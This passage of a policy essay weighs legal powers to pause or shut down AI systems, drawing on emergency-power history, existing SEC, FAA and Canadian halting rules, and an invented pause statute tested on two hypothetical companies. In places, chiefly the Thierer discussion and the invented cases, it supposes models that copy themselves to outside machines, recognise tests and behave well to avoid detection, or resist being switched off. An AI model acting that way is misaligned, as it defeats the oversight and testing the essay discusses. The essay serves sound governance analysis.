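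The fraction understates the extent of the law, because the forty include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots and twelve international texts, technical standards or company policies, most of which are not binding. But of the seven, only the laws of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam provide a way to stop a system in operation, and in the EU no public authority may use it. None of the seven mentions the servers a system runs on, the chips inside them or the power supply, which officials would need to reach if the company could not switch the system off.

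## Does the history count against a standing power to pause AI?

Rulers in Germany, India, Turkey and Egypt used crisis powers to entrench themselves, so the first premise of the argument from precedent is true. The second premise is that a power to pause AI is a crisis power, but how closely it resembles the powers those rulers used depends on the scope and length of the pause. An order against one model has little in common with Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, but a moratorium on a whole class of AI development has more, especially if it lasts a long time.

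### How a pause power compares with older emergency powers

| | Classic emergency power | Order against one model | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Everyone in the territory | One company and perhaps its cloud provider | Every developer, data-centre operators, perhaps researchers |
| What the holder gains | Detention, censorship, rule by decree | The ability to stop a product | The ability to stop an industry and inspect it |
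| How outsiders can check the danger | Often by looking | By testing the model, if they have access | By judging a forecast |
| When the danger ends | When the war ends or the flood recedes | When the company fixes the fault | At no obvious point |
| What returns if the power lapses | Suspended liberties | The service | The activity thought dangerous |

A stop order forbids a few firms from carrying out an activity. It detains nobody and doesn't let the official make other rules. Brüning could raise taxes by decree, but an official with only a stop power could not do that or ban a meeting. Devereaux thinks Rome's early dictators never seized the state because they lacked the means, and an official who can only switch off software also lacks those means.

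That is less reassuring as people come to rely on AI for news and advice. An official who switched off a popular model two weeks before an election would come close to shutting down a newspaper. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called a mandated switch over any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". The power would also grow without any change in the law as more hospitals and newsrooms adopted models that an official could switch off.

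A more likely abuse, which the cross-country studies did not measure, is favouring allied firms and punishing critics. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Kill Switch Act would give the switch to an administration that had blacklisted Anthropic and branded it "radical left". The administration might not need to issue an order. A company that fears one may drop contract terms the government dislikes or stop criticising it publicly, and a court would then have no decision to review. The third premise, that the holder will probably abuse the power, is therefore more plausible if "abuse" means favouritism rather than entrenchment.

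Outsiders would also find it hard to tell an honest order from a dishonest one. The fighting in Marawi and the lorries in Ottawa were visible to anyone there. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, which the IT auditors' association ISACA published while the June directive was still secret, called it "almost impossible to know" from outside whether Anthropic or the government was right. Anthropic could at least test its own finished model. If an official claims that a half-trained model will soon be able to design a virus, even the developer can only offer a competing forecast. If the official stops the training and no disaster follows, that doesn't show whether the pause prevented one or the forecast was wrong. El Salvador's government benefits from a similar ambiguity when it treats low crime as proof that its state of emergency works.

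A moratorium also lacks a natural end, because the knowledge of how to build AI keeps improving. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a dangerous model takes 90,000 chips to train today, then at the slow rate 10,000 chips could train it in the same time after two years, and about 1,100 could after four. At the fast rate, 25 chips would be enough after two years.

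A moratorium would bind only a few firms at first. To keep it effective, a government would have to keep lowering the limit, and would eventually reach universities and small firms. It could lower the limit more slowly by restricting research, which Barnett thinks would be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months, but then it would be policing what people study as well as what companies build.

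### What happens when a pause lapses

Sunset clauses are based on the judgment that keeping a power too long is worse than ending it too soon. If El Salvador's Assembly failed to renew the state of emergency, detainees would regain the right to a lawyer, and the government could still prosecute gang members under ordinary law. But if a legislature failed to renew an AI pause, developers could resume training from saved copies of their models the same day.

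Some of what they then did might be permanent. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Even if a developer deleted such a model, it could not prove to a foreign government that no copy remained, because the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. The ratings are the judgments of one researcher, whose institute wants a halt, but the point about copying does not depend on his other views.

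Ackerman's escalator requires a larger majority for each renewal, so that emergencies are hard to prolong. If it were applied to an AI pause, a smaller minority could force a restart at each successive renewal. The table shows what would happen if both houses of the US Congress had to renew a pause and every member voted.

| Share needed | House votes to continue | House votes to force a restart | Senate votes to continue | Senate votes to force a restart |
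|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 218 | 218 | 51 | 50 |
| 60% | 261 | 175 | 60 | 41 |
| 70% | 305 | 131 | 70 | 31 |
| 80% | 348 | 88 | 80 | 21 |

Either house could end the pause alone, so at the last step 21 senators, from as few as 11 states, could overrule the other 514 members of Congress. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and they would need to win over fewer than half as many senators as under a simple majority rule.

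Whether this is a fault depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that wrongly restarting would do 19 times as much harm as two months of needless pause. A legislator should then vote to continue the pause if they think there is more than a 5% chance that the danger is real, because 5% of 19 equals 95% of 1. If 75 senators put the chance at 10% and 25 put it at 1%, the average is 7.75%, which is above 5%. The pause still ends, because 75 votes fall short of the 80 needed. But the figure of 19 is invented, and the two sides would never agree on it. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally harmful should vote to continue only if the chance is above 50%, and would be glad to see this pause end.

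Reversing the default, so that a pause continued until Congress passed a law to end it, would not solve the problem. A president who wanted to keep the pause could veto the law and would need only 34 senators to uphold the veto. A minority could then prolong a pause that most legislators thought pointless. Trump kept his border emergency going in 2019 by vetoing Congress's resolution to end it.

Some older safety powers make stopping the default. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point to the emergency shutdown systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. Regulators treat aircraft similarly. The US government grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, and it did not let the plane carry passengers again until Boeing had changed the design, 20 months later. Congress did not have to vote every two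 months to keep the plane grounded. These examples support suspending a single faulty AI model quite well, but they support a moratorium less well, because aviation regulators know roughly what a safe aircraft looks like, and there is no agreed test for a safe superintelligence. Without such a test, a pause that ends only when developers prove safety might never end.

### The risk that nobody uses the power

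Most of the history concerns leaders who used emergency powers too readily, but an executive opposed to slowing AI might never use a pause power. In September 2026 President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Axios had reported earlier that month that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Under the Kill Switch Act, a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss would issue the orders.

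Other people with influence over the decision were also reluctant. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objected when Anthropic's chief executive called for a collective slowdown. In Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026), Senator Kennedy says he sees "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for doing anything about AI. Britain's government has refused to take a shutdown power.

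Governments can be slow to stop a product that matters to the national economy, even when they have a routine for doing so. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The United States, where Boeing builds the plane, waited one more day. The delay was short, but the danger was much easier to see than a flaw in a model's training would be.

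Public opinion might not force an unwilling president to act. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors cite another in which 86% supported a mandatory off switch. Neither poll changed the administration's position that autumn.

A president who opposes slowing the AI industry may still stop a company he dislikes. The administration that refused to slow the industry in September had forced Anthropic's two newest models offline in June. Officials gave a reason for that order, so it does not prove bias, but it shows that a general dislike of regulation does not rule out such orders. A pause power held by such a president could give the public little protection and still endanger his critics.

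Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a situation will call for a stop during a president's term. The law prevents the harm in 8% of terms if the president would act in time in eight out of ten such situations, but in only 1% if the president would do so in one out of ten. The chance of an order against a critic need not be any lower in the second case.

That makes the power much less valuable under some presidents, but a statute outlasts the person in office, and politicians change their minds. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required shutdown switches. On 18 September 2026, he set up a panel of experts and told it to consider a shutdown switch.

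### The case for having no such power

Thierer's best argument is that officials are more likely to misuse a shutdown power than to stop a disaster with it. He told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use the Kill Switch Act immediately against a cyber intrusion. A runaway system might do its damage in minutes, before a cabinet secretary had consulted two other officials. An official acting on a grudge would have no such deadline. If both points are right, the law would be too slow for the emergencies it was written for but could still be abused.

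He also expects the law to change how companies behave when there is no emergency. Companies that would otherwise have competed on safety might build whatever switch the regulations describe and then stop improving. Foreign developers would not have to comply. The article in Reason compares this to commercial drones, and blames China's dominance of that market on years of American approvals and paperwork. Thierer's own example is delivering blood by drone, which he says is possible in Africa but illegal in America.

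R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government may now shut down an AI company whenever someone reports a flaw. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* warns that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read messages, which an attacker might also have used.

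Senator Rand Paul's objection is mainly about procedure. According to Fox News, he thought it "crazy" for the Senate to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day, and wanted to hear from people who work in AI first. The bill he was blocking left companies in control of the switch, so he has not ruled out every government power. But his worry that it would affect search engines and medical software applies at least as strongly if an official controls the switch.

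Some of these arguments have good replies. The drone comparison is weak because the drone rules meant years of approvals and paperwork, whereas a stop power costs a company little beyond maintaining the switch until an official uses it. Anthropic already had a working switch in June, and under the Kill Switch Act the company would still operate it. The law would therefore not necessarily give hackers a new way in, though detailed rules on how companies must build the switch might.

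The harder problem for Thierer is that a government can force a shutdown without a standing power to do so. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when no law of the kind he opposes existed. A consistent opponent would also have to narrow the export laws and other statutes that a president might stretch. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling helps with that, because it makes it harder to read large powers into vague old statutes. But the courts never ruled on the June order while it was in force, so the tariff ruling did not help Anthropic.

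### The case for building it in advance

Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to, even among people who see no need to stop now. Barnett's later paper adds that waiting could destroy the option. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which fill large buildings that inspectors can find. A single cluster of a few chips can then run the finished model. Governments therefore have their best chance of control before a dangerous model exists, and they may not know when that chance is about to end. Barnett recommends several steps now:

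- tracking chips, partly with devices that report their location
- keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places
- developing ways to tell training from other uses of chips
- requiring developers to report their models' capabilities
- opening talks with China

None of these would stop anyone from training a model today, and he considers their costs relatively small.

The history also supports a legal argument for creating the power before a crisis. Officials who improvise choose the power with the fewest conditions. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentary on the June shutdown, says the government reached for "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Legislatures that write new powers during a crisis do not do much better. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act and America's Patriot Act both passed within weeks of an attack, and most of their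 temporary powers outlived their first expiry dates. A legislature that debates a power before a crisis can at least argue about what should trigger it while people are calm.

ControlAI, the group behind the British kill-switch amendment, campaigns for a shutdown power on similar grounds. But a law alone would not be enough. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. They think that if private firms will not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go through the courts.

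Critics can reply that a new power leaves the old ones in place. South Africa's constitution had strict rules for a state of emergency when Covid-19 arrived, but the government used an ordinary disaster law instead. The White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days before the June order. The argument that a written power has more limits works only if officials cannot avoid those limits by using another statute.

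The systems used to enforce a pause could also be misused. Barnett writes that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same systems as halting it. This gives governments flexibility, but a government that never ordered a halt could also use the same chip monitoring to hold back a company it disliked. His recommendations are mostly about technical capacity and say little about legal limits on its use. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of authoritarian lock-in "Mid" under both their own plan and today's light regulation, so in their view an off switch adds little to that risk. These ratings are impressions rather than measurements, and someone who fears governments more than AI would rate the two approaches differently.

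### Oren Gross and breaking the law openly

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, rejects a choice that the other two positions share, between writing an emergency power into law and trying to manage without one. He calls his alternative the Extra-Legal Measures model. Its reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Grave emergencies call for extraordinary measures, and officials will take them whatever the constitution says.
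2. If the law makes room for those measures, they will seep into ordinary law and stay there.
3. The law should therefore keep its prohibitions absolute.
4. An official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may commit it, but must openly admit having done so.
5. The public, directly or through its representatives, then decides whether to punish the official or approve the act.

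Punishment could mean resignation, prosecution, a civil suit or impeachment. Approval could mean a law that protects the official from liability, or re-election after a campaign in which the act was a major issue. Gross wants the official to be unsure which will follow, because an official who risks prison will think harder than one who can cite a statute.

Gross's example is a captured bomber who will not reveal where the bomb is. He expects the police to torture her and then deny it or find a legal excuse. He would rather they admitted breaking the law than have judges issue warrants for torture, since warrants would make it routine. He has evidence that such powers spread. Israeli governments used emergency orders to send strikers back to work even when nothing was urgent, because this was easier than negotiating. One study he cites calls this a "narcotic effect".

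Under this model, the government would have no standing power to pause AI. If an AI system were attacking hospitals and nobody could lawfully stop it, an official would send people to the data centre to shut the system down, announce that this was illegal, and ask Congress for forgiveness. This approach covers dangers that no legislature foresaw, and it leaves the next president no ready-made power to use against a critic. It might suit the case in the Brown University paper, where the developer cannot reach its own system and a court order would take too long.

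But Gross's model fits AI less well than it fits the bomber. He limits it to violent crises such as wars, rebellions and terrorist attacks. An AI-run attack on hospitals might count, but a training run that might produce a dangerous AI next year would not. Also, a police officer can break the law alone, while an official who wants to stop an AI system usually needs help from engineers or a utility company. Their lawyers would tell them to refuse, and refusing is easy when the official admits the order is illegal.

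It is also hard to get officials to admit that they have exceeded their legal powers. In June, the commerce secretary cited two legal provisions and never admitted going beyond them, which is how Gross expects officials to behave. American presidents now have less to fear from such an admission, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and they can pardon subordinates for federal crimes. Voters also cannot judge a second-term president's actions through re-election.

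Approval afterwards is worth little unless the people giving it are free to refuse. India's parliament rewrote the election law retrospectively to save Indira Gandhi's seat while some of its members were in detention. Gross requires open debate and free elections, but a leader determined to stay in power would remove those first. Even a free public would struggle to judge a successful AI shutdown, because the disaster it was meant to prevent would not have happened. Gross's model might suit a shutdown lasting one night, but it cannot support a pause of several years, which needs rules that companies can read and follow.

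### The facts on which they disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. Barnett and Scher expect loss of control to be the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon. Thierer sees much less to fear in the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. By most accounts, he said, the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". If he is right, ordinary security work can deal with such incidents. If the models were pursuing something nobody had asked for, a later version might resist being switched off. Investigators could narrow this disagreement by examining the records of such incidents, but the records would not show what more capable models will do.

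The amount of warning matters almost as much. With several months' notice, a legislature could hold the hearings Paul wants and write a law. With a few hours, the only choices would be an existing power or an illegal act. Barnett says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. But a government could use the same uncertainty to justify acting at any time, which is what opponents of vague triggers fear. Congress has also been slow. According to Fox News, it has passed no legislation to put guardrails on AI development in the three years since senators first met technology executives to plan some.

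Thierer, Barnett and Scher, and Gross also disagree about what officials do when the law gives them no power. Thierer's position works best if officials mostly hold back. Barnett and Scher's depends on officials accepting the limits of a statute once there is one. Gross assumes officials will act anyway and hopes they will admit it. In June 2026 officials did not hold back, which counts against Thierer, and they claimed to be acting lawfully, which counts against Gross. It is still unknown whether they would have obeyed the limits of a proper pause law, because the United States has never had one.

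## Drafting a pause power with the known failures in mind

American and Canadian officials can already halt trading in a share, ground an airline or ban public gatherings at short notice. Each of these powers has a short time limit or a quick outside review, and a pause statute could borrow from all three.

The statute outlined below is an invented example of what that might look like. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat restrictions on AI, recommends some of the statute's safeguards. The terms on technical experts, compensation and restarting are adapted from other fields and are not anyone's published proposal for AI. The statute covers orders against a single model or training run, since a legislature that wants an industry-wide moratorium can pass an ordinary law.

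### Halting powers that already exist

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to 10 business days without hearing the company first. In a wider market emergency, the U.S. Code lets it change or suspend trading rules for the same period. It can extend an emergency order only if it finds that the emergency still exists, and never beyond 30 calendar days in total. The SEC first used its emergency power after the September 11 attacks, when an emergency order could last at most 10 business days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001) would have allowed up to 90 calendar days, but Congress settled on 30 in 2004.

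The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificate that an airline needs to fly. According to GAO, Congress's auditing agency, the airline can normally keep operating until its case ends, but an emergency order stops it at once. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), to review whether there is an emergency. The NTSB must answer within five days, according to OpenJurist's *49 USC 44709*. If it finds no emergency, the airline can fly again while the case continues. The NTSB must decide the whole appeal within 60 days. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same 48-hour and five-day deadlines but no separate reviewer.

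Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) relies more on Parliament. A public order emergency, the type the government declared in 2022, ends after 30 days unless the cabinet continues it. The cabinet must give both houses its reasons within seven sitting days, and either house can then end the emergency by voting against it. Later, ten senators or twenty members of the Commons can force another vote in their own house.

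### The trigger

The hypothetical statute would allow a pause order only if a named model had crossed a danger threshold the government published in advance. One threshold might be that the model copies itself to outside machines and keeps running there in more than 10% of trials. The government would publish the test method and the result, but could keep the exact test questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

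*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers commit in advance to safety measures for each dangerous capability. It describes a voluntary Chinese framework with "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can stop further development or release. Under the invented statute, a developer whose model crossed a yellow line would have to let government testers examine the copies it saves during training, but only crossing a red line would permit a pause order. An order against a half-trained model could then be based on a test of that model, not only on a forecast.

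Testers also need to hear about incidents early. In June 2026, Representative Moran introduced a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

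Under Article 48, German governments could treat a budget deficit as a danger to public order, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic stated no test. Published thresholds would prevent both problems, but the government would have to write a new threshold before it could act on an unforeseen danger. The time limits Mark and Scher list suggest this could take seven months to a year: up to 90 days for a White House review, 30 to 180 for public comment, and up to 90 for a second review. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from both White House reviews, which could save six months.

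A government could also set a threshold so low that every leading model crossed it, then enforce it only against firms it disliked. The statute would therefore require officials to run the same test on comparable models and publish the results within five days of an order, rather than leave the comparison to the company, as happened with Anthropic in June.

### Separating the finding from the order

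Under the hypothetical statute, a technical institute would make the finding, and a cabinet secretary would decide whether to issue an order. The secretary could not issue one without a finding. By contrast, Hindenburg made both decisions himself, and Canada's cabinet declared its 2022 emergency despite its intelligence service's assessment of the protests. The finding would have to be in writing, just as the U.S. Code requires each aviation order to include the facts that support it.

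This step would take some hours, and more people would know about an unfixed weakness. A president could also get round it by replacing the institute's director with someone more obliging. Giving the director a fixed term would help, but presidents do not always respect an agency's independence. President Trump, for example, dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman in May 2025. As a second safeguard, the testers themselves would sign the results and could attach a dissent for the reviewing judges.

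A secretary might also ignore a serious finding, so the statute would give the secretary three days to issue an order or publish reasons for refusing. Public embarrassment is a weak remedy, but if the institute could issue orders itself, the same people would again judge the danger and use the power.

### A closed list and a ten-day limit

An order could do only four things:

- suspend a model or one of its capabilities
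- stop a named training run
- require the developer to preserve the model's weights and records
- require a cloud provider or data-centre operator to carry out the order if the developer can't or won't

The pause law would list the orders officials could give, so they could not seize the model, censor its answers on politics, search researchers' homes or demand new contract terms. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution had no such list, and Brüning used it to raise taxes. Canada's Emergencies Act lists the subjects on which the cabinet may make orders, and forbids the cabinet from using those orders to change the Act.

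The list would also make an order easier to defend in court. Mark and Scher expect American judges to be stricter with rules about what a model may write than with rules that apply regardless of content, so an order to stop a model from copying itself would be easier to defend than one restricting its answers. But a closed list may leave out the one measure that would work. This list, for example, does not let officials cut off a building's electricity.

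Officials could get more than the list allows by bargaining, as they did with Anthropic in June, because a company whose product is offline will agree to many demands. The statute would make promises obtained this way unenforceable unless a judge had approved them.

The first order would last ten days, and the secretary could issue only one on the same set of facts. The SEC's history shows why the ban on repeat orders is necessary. From April 1975 to May 1976, the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin's shares by issuing 37 ten-day orders in a row. A shareholder, Samuel Sloan, sued, and in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court held that ten days was the maximum for any single set of circumstances, even if the SEC reconsidered the need for a suspension each time.

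Evaluators may need more than ten days to understand a new kind of model, and a government that wants a second order can usually find some new fact about a complex system. A ten-day pause can also do lasting damage. In July 2026 two Republican members of Congress asked the SEC to suspend trading in Chinese companies' shares for ten business days whenever the government added them to a national-security list. Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) warns that a temporary suspension can become "a practical death sentence for a stock". Granting the request would also turn a power meant to protect investors into a tool of foreign policy.

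### Renewal and review by judges

Three federal appeals judges, drawn by lot, would hear challenges to the order and decide whether to renew it. The company would have 48 hours to file a challenge, and the judges would have five days to rule. The government would have to prove its case, and the order would lapse if the judges missed their deadline. Mark and Scher derive similar safeguards from free speech cases about licences: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden of proof on the government.

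The judges could renew the order once, for up to 60 days. American presidents renew their own emergencies, and in Egypt a parliament controlled by Mubarak's party renewed his state of emergency for three decades. Judges with lifetime appointments are harder to control, although a party that stays in power long enough will have appointed most of them. Congress could vote on renewals instead, perhaps with a larger majority required each time, as Ackerman proposes. But most legislators cannot assess a technical test, and a company's rivals would lobby them to keep its product off the market.

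Two technical experts with security clearance would assist the judges. The Philippine Supreme Court had no such help when it ruled on martial law in 2017. The judges would choose one expert, and the company would choose the other from a list kept by the courts. Both could see the secret evidence and repeat the government's test. They could then question the company's engineers if a judge approved the questions, whereas Britain's special advocates normally cannot consult the detainee after seeing the secret evidence.

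Each additional expert could leak a method for making the model dangerous. Suitable experts may also be scarce, since many people with the right skills work for the company or a competitor.

A government that expected to lose might withdraw the order on the fourth day and call the case moot. The SEC tried a similar argument against Sloan after its last suspension ended. The Supreme Court rejected it because such short orders would always end before a court could review them, and the SEC was reasonably likely to suspend the same shares again. The invented statute would require the judges to finish every case they started. It would also copy a rule that limits review to the information the SEC had when it acted, so officials could not defend an order with reasons they thought of later.

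### Notice, inquiry and compensation

The secretary would have to send the finding and the order to the leaders of both parties in Congress within 24 hours, and publish a version without the secret details within a week. Canada's law shows that legislators can review even secret orders. Within two days, the cabinet must send any order it keeps secret to a parliamentary committee that includes every recognised party in the Commons. The members swear an oath of secrecy, and the committee can revoke the order. Congress could set up a similar committee but could not give it the power to revoke orders, because the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983.

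Congress could at least demand that the secretary testify within 14 days. A majority that wanted to protect the secretary might still change the rules so that the deadline never arrived, as House Republicans did in 2025 to avoid votes on Trump's tariff emergencies.

As in Canada, an independent inquiry would have to begin within 60 days of the end of each order and report within 360. It would come too late to help the company, but it could obtain the messages that show why officials acted. It could not make a government respond. In March 2024, a year after Canada's inquiry reported, the responsible minister said the government needed more time because it was appealing a court ruling, according to an online encyclopaedia's entry on the *Emergencies Act*. The Attorney General of Canada had also cited the inquiry and the parliamentary committee when asking the Federal Court to dismiss challenges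 to the emergency. A pause statute should therefore state that an inquiry does not replace a court case.

Canada's law provides reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers loss because of an emergency measure. But claimants must give up any right to sue the government over it, and the cabinet can cap the amount. A company would have to choose between the money and a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

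The invented statute would compensate a company for its provable losses only if the judges set the order aside, and would not require it to give up any claim. The money would come from the secretary's department. This might make an honest official too cautious, because a company that earns $20 billion a year would lose about $550 million in ten days. A company that still needed the government's goodwill might never claim compensation.

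### Restarting

An order that simply expired would allow a sudden restart, while one that lasted until the developer proved the model safe might never end.

The SEC's rules on trading suspensions suggest a compromise. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, shares listed on an exchange start trading again automatically when a suspension ends. Shares that trade elsewhere stay unquoted until a broker has met the ordinary requirements for quoting them, so an ordinary safeguard still applies to them after the emergency power has ended.

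Aviation law also connects emergency orders to ordinary procedure. When the FAA issues an emergency order without notice, it must immediately begin a formal proceeding about the emergency (FindLaw's *Regulations and orders*). Once the hazard is no longer imminent, the agency can lift some emergency orders and propose ordinary ones instead (CustomsMobile's *Emergency orders*).

The invented statute would work in a similar way:

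1. The government must file an ordinary court case within three days of the emergency order. If it doesn't, all restraint ends on the tenth day.
2. If the emergency order ends before the court has ruled, the judges who reviewed it can impose temporary conditions for up to 90 days. They must choose the lightest conditions that contain the danger, and they can impose none if the evidence did not support the finding.
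3. The court then either dismisses the case or issues an injunction that states which test the model must pass. The developer can ask for a retest at any time, and the institute has 14 days to carry it out.

A model with a faulty safeguard might return to the market during the 90 days with one capability switched off. A half-trained model that could copy itself might have to stay as it was until the court ruled. The emergency order, its renewal and the temporary conditions could together last at most 160 days. After that, the government would need an injunction under the ordinary rules.

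This would avoid a sudden restart without letting the secretary prolong the pause alone. It also resembles how France ended its emergency in 2017, by moving the main powers into ordinary law. The risk is smaller here because each case concerns one model and the government has to prove its claim. But officials could still delay a retest, so a court-appointed expert would run it if the institute missed its deadline.

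A licensing system could replace the court case. Mark and Scher discuss one in which developers would need approval to train a model, release its weights or sell access to it, much as aircraft makers need certification. The United States has no such system for AI.

If nobody can name a test that would prove a model safe, the hypothetical statute would limit an injunction to one year, after which Congress would have to pass a law to continue the ban. This limit brings back the risk of a sudden restart, but a legislature should decide whether to impose a ban with no foreseeable end.

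### Closing the other routes

These limits wouldn't matter if the secretary could use export controls instead, so the statute would bar officials from using any other law to stop a domestic AI service because of what the model can do. The government would lose a tool that might be faster in some emergencies, and lawyers would argue about what the ban covers, since export controls also have proper uses against foreign buyers.

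Presidents have ignored exclusivity clauses before. In 1978 Congress made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of wiretapping inside the United States. After September 11, President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency bypass the Act, and his lawyers argued that Congress's later authorisation of military force allowed it. But an exclusivity clause would at least have given Anthropic a clear legal argument in June.

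### Two invented cases

Suppose the statute is in force and the government uses it against two companies. Alder is training a model that can copy itself. Birch sells a popular model, and its chief executive has criticised the president. A model reaches the red line if it copies itself in 10% of trials, or if it helps with cyberattacks in 10% of trials.

| Time after the order | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
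| Before the order | After 30 hours of work, testers confirm that the half-trained model copied itself in 6 of 20 trials | The president replaces the institute's director, and the new one issues a finding that Birch's model helped with cyberattacks in 12 of 100 trials |
| Hour 2 | Alder stops the run and saves a copy | Birch's service goes offline |
| Day 1 | Congressional leaders receive the finding | Congressional leaders receive the finding, with a dissent from two testers |
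| Day 2 | Alder challenges the order | Birch challenges the order |
| Day 3 | The government files an ordinary court case | The government files an ordinary court case |
| Day 5 | The institute reports that no comparable model copied itself | The institute publishes no comparison |
| Day 7 | The experts see copying in 7 of 20 trials, and the judges uphold the order | The experts find that four rival models helped in 11 to 14 of 100 trials, and the judges set the order aside |
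| Day 10 | The judges renew the order for 60 days | Birch has been back online for three days |
| Day 70 | A revised model copies itself in none of 40 trials, and training resumes with a test of each saved copy | Birch is claiming compensation |
| Month 5 | The court closes the case | A judge awards Birch its losses |
| By month 14 | The inquiry reports on how long the testing took | The inquiry has published messages about why the president replaced the director |

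The evidence against Alder is strong. A model whose true rate of copying itself was 10% would do so in six or more of 20 trials only about 1% of the time. The retest is also persuasive, because such a model would get through 40 trials without copying itself only about 1.5% of the time.

The statute covers Alder's model because someone had written a threshold for self-copying and the model did not hide the ability. If the model had recognised the test and behaved well, the institute would have found nothing and the secretary could not have acted. If it had copied itself to thousands of home computers during the 30 hours of testing, an order to Alder and its data centre would have come too late. A secretary who opposed all AI regulation could also have published a page of reasons and let the run continue.

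Separating the finding from the order no longer protects Birch once the president replaces the director. The comparison with rival models still guards against abuse, because the secretary could keep Birch offline only by stopping the four rivals as well, including any that the president likes.

If Birch earns $3.65 billion a year, it still loses $70 million over the seven days, and the judge can award it that amount. If one customer in twenty never returns, Birch also loses about $180 million a year, and it may struggle to prove that the order caused those customers to leave.

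If Birch's model had instead helped with cyberattacks in 30 of 100 trials and its rivals' models in 5, the judges would uphold the order despite the president's grudge. That seems right, because the public would face the same danger whatever his motive. If a model from a company he favoured later got the same result, the secretary would have to stop it too or publicly explain why not.

An official could abuse the pause power without formally using it, by phoning Birch, mentioning the power, and suggesting that its chief executive stop criticising the president. If the chief executive agreed, there would be no finding or order for the judges to review. A duty to publish every informal request to an AI company would help only if someone on the call was willing to report it.
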